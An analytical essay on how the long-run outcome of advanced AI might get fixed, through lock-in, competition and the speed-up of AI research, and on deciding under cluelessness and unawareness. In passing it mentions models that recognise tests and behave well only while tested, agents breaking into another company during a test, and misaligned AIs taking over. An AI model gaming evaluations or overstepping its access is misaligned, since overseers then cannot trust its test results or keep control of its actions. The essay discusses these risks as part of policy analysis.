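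Selection can work even when the advantage is small. Suppose machines entirely run 1% of an economy, and this part grows by 5% a year while the human-managed part grows by 3%. The machine-run part will make up half the economy after about 240 years. If AI made both parts grow ten times as fast, at 50% and 30%, this would take only about 32 years. No one has to want this result, and a manager who dislikes it can do little except keep humans in charge of a firm that shrinks relative to the others.

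*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, adds that people could lose their influence without any single great advance in AI, so regulators who test each new model for dangerous abilities could pass every one and still miss the problem. The paper argues that prevention would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and social changes that researchers have yet to work out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the economic part of the scenario, in which people lose their jobs to machines and can no longer afford necessities. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after developers have built the AI, through how society adopts it and provides for people who lose their income.

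A critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters because people keep some bargaining power as long as there is important work that machines cannot do. Society might also resist progress. Millions of newly unemployed people would still have votes, at least at first, and a 30-year process would span several elections.

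| | A ruling group fixes the outcome | Competition decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | One country or company pulls far ahead and puts loyal machines in charge of its forces | Rivals stay close together and each hands more work to machines |
| Lasting result | Whatever the rulers valued when they took control | Whatever grows fastest, even if nobody wanted it |
| What could stop it | Divided power, and soldiers or machines that refuse unlawful orders | Agreements among all the main rivals, and incomes that do not depend on work |
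| How the remedy could backfire | Divided power intensifies competition | Whoever enforces the agreements becomes the ruling group |

The early signs point more towards competition, since the leading American companies were no more than two months apart in early 2026. MacAskill expects this to change if AI starts improving itself very quickly, because even a small lead could then become decisive. That depends on rivals being unable to copy or steal what the leader has found.

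Competition could itself end in lock-in, as in MacAskill's example of space settlement. If the first group to reach a star could always defend it, the groups that were strongest or richest when settlement began could keep most of the universe's resources indefinitely, and selection among them would stop. This might happen soon after superintelligence, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy they could reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

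### How early influence washes out

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), offers a way to put a number on the disagreement. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions may affect the far future. A natural objection is that later events will wash those effects out. Tarsney represents these events by a yearly rate, *r*. If *r* is constant, the chance that an early influence still makes a difference after *t* years is

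$$e^{-rt}$$

and the influence lasts 1/*r* years on average.

| Disrupting events per year | Expected persistence | Still matters after 100 years | Still matters after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

A decision can stop making a difference in two ways. Suppose a government gives citizens the right to appeal to a human against any decision by a machine. The effect ends if a later government abolishes the right, or once the country would have adopted it anyway. If each has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, the effect has about a 1% chance of ending each year. The law would last 200 years on average, but the government's decision would make a difference for only about 100.

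Even human extinction's effect on the long-run future can fade, because another civilisation may replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Tarsney assumes that such replacements, from Earth or elsewhere, arrive at most once every million years.

He tests the objection by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Spent on public health programmes, it would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is to spend it on reducing the risk of extinction. He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it would cut the risk over that period by only one percentage point, so $1 million cuts it by two in a hundred trillion. He then asks how rare disrupting events would have to be from the year 3022 onwards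 for the second option to have the higher expected value.

If humanity settles other star systems, disrupting events would have to be no more frequent than about one every 7,400 years. If it stays on Earth, they would have to be far rarer, about one every 83 million years. But the result is very sensitive to the other assumptions. If $1 million bought a reduction of one in ten billion, and civilisation in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as today, one event every 170 years would be rare enough, even without settling the stars.

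Nobody knows *r*, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Someone who thinks rates of 1% and 0.01% are equally likely should expect an influence to last (100 + 10,000)/2 = 5,050 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only 198 years. The small chance of a very stable future therefore contributes most of the expected value. This makes Tarsney uneasy, because the case for longtermism may then depend on several unlikely assumptions with a joint probability of one in a billion billion or less. Many people doubt that such tiny probabilities should decide what we do.

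He suspects that efforts to prevent extinction have more lasting effects than efforts to improve institutions or values, since later people can undo those improvements or make them themselves. MacAskill would say that this is true of the world before AGI. If a constitution can have immortal enforcers, *r* for institutions might fall from perhaps 1% a year to almost zero, and a decision about institutions could matter for as long as extinction does.

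Whether *r* will fall is hard to settle. MacAskill expects fewer disruptions as society runs out of things to discover. Tarsney notes that 100 years ago people could hardly have imagined most of today's worst dangers, and that new abilities may bring new ones. Both could be right if there is more disruption for some decades or centuries and less after that. In that case, an attempt to lock in the future too early would probably fail, and the people in power when disruption declined would matter most.

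A low *r* also does not help people who do not know which way to steer. Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. He argues that an ordinary person who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. This is convincing where a few leaders can decide, but less so under intense competition, where every leader might agree with the book and still fear being the only one to act on it.

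### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

When any of this becomes possible depends heavily on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

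METR compared the progress of Anthropic's models since October 2025 with their progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's older models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

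The figure applies to well-specified tasks, so it may not hold for messier work. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

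Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is plausible but far from certain, because the interval for the speedup starts at 1.5, below the required factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning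 threshold.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran by itself and said that humans would keep overseeing it.

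The two statements need not conflict. AI could be doing much of the research while progress stays at its old rate, if the remaining problems have become harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. Developers could also release models more often without improving them faster. Still, a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence of a change in speed than a measurement such as METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents as speeding up the company's research but still uneven in their abilities.

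### From faster research to a fixed outcome

Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Much depends on whether it does compound, which we can see by calculating how long developers would take to make the progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate.

| What happens to the speed of progress | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It stays at 1.4 times the old rate | About 7 years |
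| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| The first year's worth takes 6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before | About 3 years 3 months |
| The first year's worth takes 6 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before | 12 months |

We cannot tell from METR's study which row is right, because one measured speed-up does not show whether the next will be larger. Google's October report fits none of the rows. But a twofold speed-up at one leading company is enough to make the faster rows worth planning for, especially as most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

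Superintelligence would not fix the outcome by itself. A ruling group would still need AI that reliably shared its goals, control over the means of force, and no rival able to resist. Competition would still take time to push people out of firms and governments. The research data have almost no bearing on these steps. A country could lose its chance to steer the outcome before superintelligence arrives, if its government used weaker AI to entrench itself for ten years and then kept extending its hold on power.

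That possibility gives governments a reason to be careful now about making commitments permanent, even if they doubt that lock-in is near. Two countries that agree to let machines enforce a treaty could have it expire after 20 years unless both renew it, and require that the machines be designed to allow shutdown on that date. They would lose some stability if the treaty turned out to be good. They would also have to draft it to cover 20 years of inventions and disputes that neither side can predict.

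## How to decide when the possible outcomes cannot all be listed

Negotiators who draft such a treaty have to choose between versions of it without knowing everything that could happen under each. Standard decision theory does not cover their situation. It recommends the option with the highest expected value, which for an option *a* is

$$EV(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, v(a, s)$$

Here *s* stands for a scenario, *p*(*s*) for the negotiators' credence in it, and *v*(*a*, *s*) for the value of choosing *a* if that scenario happens. To use the formula, they need a complete list of scenarios, credences that add up to 1, and a value for each option in each scenario. For the end game, the first of these requirements to fail is the complete list, although most public argument about AI concerns the credences. If the credences in the listed scenarios add up to 1, none is left for a scenario that nobody has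 thought of.

Adding a row labelled "something else" covers the unlisted outcomes but may not settle which option is best. A negotiator might give that row a credence of 20%, perhaps because about one treaty in five has met with a complete surprise, but she can't say how well each version of the treaty would do in it. If the value could be anything from −100 to 100, the row could raise or lower an option's expected value by up to 20 points, which may be far more than the difference between the options.

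### Crucial considerations

A missing item does the most damage when it is a crucial consideration, meaning a fact or argument that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. Bostrom gives the example of a hiker who is working out how much water she can pour out to lighten her load and exactly which way to walk. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her work on the direction is worthless.

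Several crucial considerations that point in alternating directions make up what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His main example, which draws on Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Do not fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
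3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Do not add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Fund it heavily now, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier starts with less knowledge, so it takes longer and leaves more time to prepare.
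6. Oppose the funding, so that superintelligence or worldwide surveillance comes first and can guard against the new weapons.
7. Do not oppose it, because that would make enemies of the scientists. A small group could achieve more by befriending them and persuading them to add safeguards.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended there. He suspected that such ladders are especially common when people try to do what is best for the whole future. Billions of people have tried to live good lives and learned what works, but nobody has had feedback on a plan for the next million years.

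This ladder is a little less alarming than it looks. The seventh step matters to a small group that depends on scientists' goodwill, but a government could largely ignore it. People can also check some of the claims, such as whether the responsible developers are ahead and whether anyone is preparing. But someone who checked every claim on the list still would not know what the eighth step would be.

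Bostrom tentatively advises anyone who suspects that there are more steps to avoid acting hastily, especially in irreversible ways, and to fund research that might find the missing considerations. He also suggests changing estimates by less than a new argument seems to warrant. Suppose an argument moves a plan's expected value from +10 to −10, but about a quarter of such arguments have later turned out to be wrong in a way that restored the original answer. The expected value is then 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10 = −5. If half had been wrong in this way, it would be 0.

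He also suggests allowing for moral uncertainty, giving more weight to nearer and more ordinary goals until one's view of the far future stabilizes, and improving society's ability to think such questions through. He cares more about making people more likely to use their powers well than about increasing those powers.

The advice against irreversible acts is sound, but it is hard to follow when every option has some irreversible effect. A government that delays a rule on open-weight models while it looks for missing considerations cannot recall the models that companies publish in the meantime. If it bans publication, it may lose years of outside research into how those models fail. The government would have to compare these two kinds of irreversible loss using the same incomplete list of considerations.

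### Simple and complex cluelessness

The considerations we miss would matter much less if the effects nobody can foresee cancelled out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we may treat these effects as cancelling in some decisions but not in others.

Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old lady across the road. Stopping to help slightly alters both people's journeys home, which alters other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they have. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help.

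These effects do not fade with time, and they almost certainly will not add up to zero. If an act has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total typically grows with the square root of *n*. A million such effects would typically leave a net effect, good or bad, about 1,000 times the size of each one. But the helper has no reason to expect the total to be bad. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping does. These possibilities cancel out in her expected value, so she should help the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no real problem.

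Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, but no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation saves children's lives by handing out insecticide-treated bed nets. This may increase the population, although parents also tend to have fewer children when more children survive. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign money for health might also weaken the pressure on governments to fund health care themselves. The reasons for expecting good and bad effects are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

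A moratorium on advanced AI looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems, but it might also push the work into secret laboratories, or let computing power build up so that progress would be sudden once the moratorium ended. There is no agreed scale for comparing these effects, so a government can't assume that they cancel out.

Greaves points out that ordinary decisions, such as whether to take a job or have children, have the same structure. Most people make them without feeling paralysed, so the worry may be exaggerated, or she may not yet have found its real source. One possible difference is that someone who takes the wrong job will probably find out and can leave, whereas nobody will ever learn the total effect of a moratorium. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails, and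 that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

### Imprecise credences

Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should have a range of credences rather than just one. On this view, if the evidence does not favour 0.5 over 0.6, she should keep both, along with every value in between. Philosophers represent her state of mind by a set of probability functions, each a reasonable way of assigning probabilities.

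*A note against the maximality rule* describes someone whose credence that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is the whole range from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose a pause is worth 10 points if it reduces the risk and −10 if it increases it, while carrying on is worth 0. With a credence of *p*, the pause has an expected value of 20*p* − 10. This is −1 at 0.45 and 3 at 0.65, so which option is better depends on which credence in the range is used. Multiplying the stakes by a billion would not change this, because the value would still be negative at one end and positive at the other.

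Expected value theory does not settle the choice here, so the person needs another rule. One candidate is the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set. In the example, it permits both pausing and carrying on. If the range were 0.55 to 0.65 instead, pausing would have an expected value between 1 and 3, and the rule would no longer permit carrying on.

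*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) shows that the maximality rule, combined with concern for the far future, permits donating to either the Against Malaria Foundation or the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Saving a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation costs roughly $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. But on some estimates of how many people could live in the future, a change in the risk of extinction of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would outweigh all the immediate benefits. Nobody can say which donation makes extinction very slightly more likely, so at least one reasonable probability function will favour granting the wish.

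Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual ranking of the charities is right, and he does not recommend Make-A-Wish, but he cannot find a convincing decision theory that supports the ranking and gives proper weight to both the far future and our ignorance. His argument requires a wide enough set of functions, and he admits that he can defend this only by appealing to intuition. For AI policy, though, the intuition is fairly strong. People who have studied the subject for years disagree about whether a moratorium, a national project or open competition would reduce the danger, so a set that reflected all their arguments could easily leave all three policies permissible.

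The maximality rule also allows a series of choices that together give up a guaranteed gain, which is a problem for governments because they make many decisions in a row. Mogensen describes two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if some statement is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose someone's credence in the statement ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of each bet then ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, and the rule lets her turn down each in turn. Similarly, a government that judged each of its AI policies separately could reject two that would have been certain to do good together. It can reduce this problem by judging them as a package.

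Other rules have drawbacks too. A very cautious person could choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example, that means carrying on, since 0 is better than −1. But it seems unreasonable to require everyone to be that pessimistic, and someone who started from a pause as the safe default might describe the choice differently.

Another response is to make the verdict a matter of degree. Under the maximality rule, one function that ranks the options differently is enough to prevent a verdict, even if all the others agree. Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* proposes comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead. Its suggested measure divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The pause has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2, and carrying on is fixed at 0, so the pause scores 0.5. With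 the narrower range it scores 2, and any score above 1 means that the ranges do not overlap.

This gives a planner something to act on. But the answer depends on where the range ends, and hardly anyone could justify ending it at 0.45 rather than 0.40. With a range from 0.40 to 0.60, the midpoint is 0 and the case for a pause disappears.

### Discovering a new possibility

A person can have an imprecise credence only in something she has thought of. Unawareness is more basic and means not having thought of an outcome, or not being able to describe it. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), gives the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back, losing some ships and reaching India, but could not have considered discovering a continent that Europeans did not know existed.

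In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, so the list gets shorter. Karni and Vierø wanted a rule for when the list gets longer. Their answer, reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratios between the old credences should stay the same. If *A* and *B* are two incompatible possibilities that were already on the list, and *P*⁺ is the credence after the discovery, then

$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

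Suppose someone gives a credence of 50% to the world having an elected government after superintelligence, 30% to a dictator and 20% to rule by machines. She then learns of a fourth possible arrangement and gives it 20%. The first three must share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before, so they fall to 40%, 24% and 16%.

The rule also covers newly discovered links between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried yellow fever, or that the bowls were helping them breed. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but gave no credence to the possibility that the bowls were spreading the disease. A safeguard for AI could also fail because of an unsuspected link between things its designers already knew about.

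Reverse Bayesianism determines how to divide the remaining credence among the old possibilities after a discovery, but not how much credence to give the new one. It also doesn't help someone who has yet to discover anything. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to learn of consequences they cannot now imagine, giving them a credence in such a discovery and a value for whatever they might discover. This avoids part of the problem with MacIntyre's wheel, but a person still has to put a value on something she cannot describe.

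The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), accept that the rule works in many cases but deny that rationality always requires it. They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In one example, a filmgoer has considered that a film might be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She might realise that it could also be a drama, which adds to her list of possibilities. Or she might realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which divides the possibilities already on the list. In either case it seems natural to leave the odds of French against German unchanged.

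Their objection is that a new idea can change how a person understands the old possibilities, so there may be no clear way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. For example, suppose a safety evaluator thinks a company is equally likely to have trained its model well or carelessly, and that a well-trained model has a 90% chance of passing her tests while a carelessly trained one has a 30% chance. When the model passes, she puts the odds that it was trained well at 3 to 1. She then learns that a model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which had never occurred to her. She now thinks a carelessly trained model would have had a 60% chance of passing. The odds should fall to 1.5 to 1, but reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 3 to 1.

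One way to save the rule is to limit it. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples, from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, by splitting the process into two stages. People first revise their picture of what is possible, and only then extend their credences to the new picture. In the testing example, the evaluator would have to work out what "passed the test" now means before deciding which odds to keep. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the difficulty in the first stage, where the ratios are no help.

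### Does unawareness undercut all guidance about the far future?

Anthony DiGiovanni draws a much more radical conclusion about impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. They have to compare the total consequences of their actions across the whole future, but they have never thought of many of the outcomes and can describe the others only in broad terms. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers a huge range of worlds, some of which may be far worse than others.

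In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) allows for unawareness by replacing the usual single expected value with a range. The range contains a strategy's expected value under each plausible way of filling in the missing detail. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every way of filling in the detail. He argues that this is unlikely to hold for any pair of strategies, and that AI safety work does good on some reasonable assumptions and harm on others.

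DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary he published a year later, sets out the argument as three premises. First, to be justified in preferring one action to another, impartial altruists need a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. Second, they have no such reason if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that they are not justified in preferring any action to any other *on impartial grounds*. He allows that people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that do not depend on the total consequences, so he does not conclude that nothing matters.

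The simplest reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so people can ignore them. DiGiovanni answers that this assumption fails as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration, because the discovery should change what people expect of the ones still undiscovered. If researchers kept finding ways for safety work to backfire, they would have reason to suspect there were more. Robi Rahman, a reader, responded that they should then shift their estimates in that direction. But DiGiovanni thinks the evidence points in several directions at once, and that nobody knows how to combine it. This is the problem of complex cluelessness again, so anyone who thinks a best guess is good enough for that problem has little reason to change her mind.

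Gregory Lewis defends best guesses by arguing that people's judgements about what helps the world are probably at least slightly better than chance, as forecasters' judgements are on hard geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence of this for consequences on such a scale, and that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample because people notice the ones that interest them. The forecasting record partly supports him, since superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI progress and nobody has a record of predicting the end game. But the lack of a record doesn't show that people do no better than chance, so DiGiovanni still needs a reason to think any skill is too weak to matter, just as Lewis needs a reason to expect some.

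The strongest criticism, which DiGiovanni credits to Richard Ngo, is that the argument might prove too much. Everyone who crosses a road or starts a business is unaware of many possible outcomes, and nobody thinks they should suspend judgement. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life people either understand the causes well or have succeeded in similar situations before. They become clueless when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail.

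That seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes the answer depend on how far ahead a person is trying to look. A government deciding whether AI companies must guard their models against theft answers mainly to people alive now and their children, and it knows a good deal about what thieves do with stolen software. It can have good reasons for the rule over those lifetimes even if nobody could ever know the rule's effects over the next billion years.

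Some philosophers would turn this into a general policy of "bracketing", in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks it is arbitrary how to group the effects that people can weigh, and that the policy would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Bracketing could justify a rule against theft, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who cares about the end game, because it would set aside the lasting condition of the world, which is what they are asking about.

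Writers are still debating the argument. During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026, they published replies to it. DiGiovanni and Mogensen helped judge the related essay competition, and the winning entries did not change their minds much.

### What one missing scenario can do

The choice of policy can depend heavily on which outcomes are listed, even for someone who is not concerned with the far future. Suppose, for example, that a government compares three AI policies across three scenarios, using invented scores out of 10 for each policy in each scenario. It could choose the policy with the highest average score, which treats the scenarios as equally likely. Or it could use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its score falls below the best score in that scenario, and the rule picks the policy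 whose largest regret is smallest.

In scenario 1, for instance, policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 6, so B has a regret of 4. The right-hand side of the table adds a fourth scenario that nobody in the government had foreseen.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average of three | Largest regret in three | Scenario 4 | Average of four | Largest regret in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
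| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 5 | 9 | 5.25 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.67 | 4 | 0 | 3.50 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.33 | 8 | 4 | 4.25 | 8 |

With three scenarios, B has the highest average and the smallest maximum regret. It looks like the safe compromise because it is never the worst option. When the fourth scenario is included, A is best on both measures and B is worst on both.

The fourth scenario can change the answer even if it is less likely than the others. If the government follows reverse Bayesianism, the original three scenarios keep equal shares of the remaining credence, and A overtakes B once the credence in the new scenario exceeds about 7%. Minimax regret is even more sensitive because it ignores probabilities. B's regret of 9 would count in full even if the scenario had a one in a million chance, so the government would first have to decide which remote possibilities to include in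 the table.

Minimax regret also depends on having a full list of *policies*. If nobody had thought of C, the best scores in the first three scenarios would be 10, 5 and 3. A's largest regret would be 3 and B's would be 4, so the government would choose A. Adding C changes the choice to B, even though the government does not choose C either way.

### Robust decision making and scenario planning

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more thorough method at RAND, called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a candidate policy and use a computer model to see how it performs in thousands of plausible futures, rather than looking for the best policy for a predicted future. They find the futures in which the policy does badly, work out what those have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and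 run the model again.

The aim is a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. Analysts often measure this by regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, and favoured policies that later decision-makers could adjust as they learned. A government using this method would try hard to find where policy B fails before adopting it, which is clearly better than only calculating the policy's average result.

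Scenario planning is a family of methods for testing strategies against several possible futures. For AI, Convergence Analysis recommends choosing "strategic parameters", features of the world that affect which strategy is best, and combining their possible values into scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek has considered three timelines for AGI: business as usual, about 20 years, and about five years. Anthropic has considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the timelines with the difficulty levels gives nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through each one.

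The combinations can matter more than the parameters on their own. A planner might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years instead of five, and prefer safety to be easy. But if safety turns out to be easy, she might want AGI sooner for its benefits.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used parameters with 486 possible combinations, so they mostly examined each parameter separately and could not see how most of them interacted. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which gives 15,116,544 scenarios. They asked experts how likely the values were, then used a computer to reduce these to four scenarios that captured the main clusters of opinion. This makes the work possible, but it relies again on forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to make less important. Convergence Analysis itself notes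 that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts are.

These methods do overcome one kind of unawareness, because a computer can find a dangerous combination of familiar conditions that no person had thought to put together, as the French doctors never put together the bowls and the fever. If the fourth scenario in the table were such a combination, a good model might well produce it. But a model can vary only what people have built into it. If Kilian and colleagues left out one important yes-or-no question, all 15 million scenarios would contain the same unstated answer to it, and running more of them would not help. Analysts can add invented surprises, such as a plague or a very cheap source of energy, but only ones they have thought of.

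For new concepts, the problem shifts from choosing outcomes to choosing parameters. This still helps, because a list of parameters is short enough for critics to read and object to. A government could ask people who disagree with it, including foreign rivals and opponents of AI, to propose parameters its own experts had missed. It would not find everything this way, but it would be less likely to overlook something that other people already knew.

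Another reason to prefer adjustable policies is that a government can change course in response to an event it never foresaw. A table of foreseen scenarios will not show this advantage. Suppose policy D is a more flexible version of B. Keeping the ability to change course lowers the score by half a point in each of the first three scenarios, so D scores 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5. In the fourth, the government notices that something is wrong and adapts, so D scores 7, compared with 0 for B. D's largest regret across all four scenarios is 4.5, which is lower than that of any other policy. But an official who can see only the first three scenarios will reject D whichever rule she uses, because it scores worse than B in each of them.

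She needs a reason from outside the table to give up some value in the foreseen scenarios for flexibility. With these scores, and equal credences in the three foreseen scenarios, D has a higher expected value than B if the chance of the fourth is more than about 7%. To help judge that chance, the official could estimate how often past plans for AI have met with something that nobody had listed, such as agents breaking into another company during a test. She has less basis for the score of 7, which assumes that the government would notice in time and make a good change. Flexibility can also do harm, because a clause that lets a later government strengthen a treaty on AI may also let it abandon the treaty.

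## How to decide when the ultimate ends are uncertain

An official who scores policies also has to know what she wants them to achieve. Aristotle thought people always begin with that settled. "We deliberate not about ends, but about means," he wrote, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes him in *If We Succeed* (2022). In his examples, a doctor asks how to heal, not whether to, and a statesman asks how to bring about good order. Russell explains that AI researchers built their field on the same idea, in which people supply an objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it.

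Aristotle's claim that we deliberate about means, not ends, works for a doctor whose patient has a fever. It fails for a government deciding whether machines should ever govern, because people who all want good order disagree about whether order kept by wise machines would be good. We could defend the claim by making the end vaguer, such as "a good life for everyone", and treating self-government as one possible means to it. But then we would mostly be deciding what a good life includes, which is still deliberation about ends.

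### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

Uncertainty about ends matters more if the ends that decent people might choose differ substantially in value, and Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that most of them do. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if having it for certain is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early extinction.

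They first imagine what could go wrong in a world that is rich, peaceful and free. Its people might own conscious digital minds as property, or give those minds the vote and soon be outvoted. They might fill the world with blissful beings that have no knowledge or friendships, which would be a triumph if only experience matters but a terrible waste if other things matter too. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and people could choose wrongly without feeling discontented.

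Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such considerations may multiply instead of adding up. Suppose value is the product of ten factors, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.9 on all ten achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the possible value. If value were the average of the factors, the same society would achieve 90%. Their toy model multiplies five factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 999 in 1,000 is worth about 0.48, or 14 times as much.

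The 35% depends heavily on the number of factors, and nobody knows how to count them. Two factors at 90% would give 81%, and 50 would give about 0.5%. Multiplication is also more plausible for some goods than others. Freedom may have no value for beings without experiences, but a world of happy, free people who were all similar would surely keep much of its value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument does not require counting factors. They ask how value grows as a civilisation uses more resources, and find that the target is still narrow under most theories of value.

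| How someone values the future | Is the target narrow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Yes | A perfect society throughout the Milky Way would use one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies |
| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Yes | Humanity can affect so little of the universe that value still grows almost in proportion |
| Humanity's own contribution has a low limit, and good and bad things count separately | Yes | One bad star system among 10²² could cancel half the value |
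| Humanity's own contribution has a low limit, after subtracting the bad from the good | No | A large civilisation can contain much that is bad and still come close to the limit |

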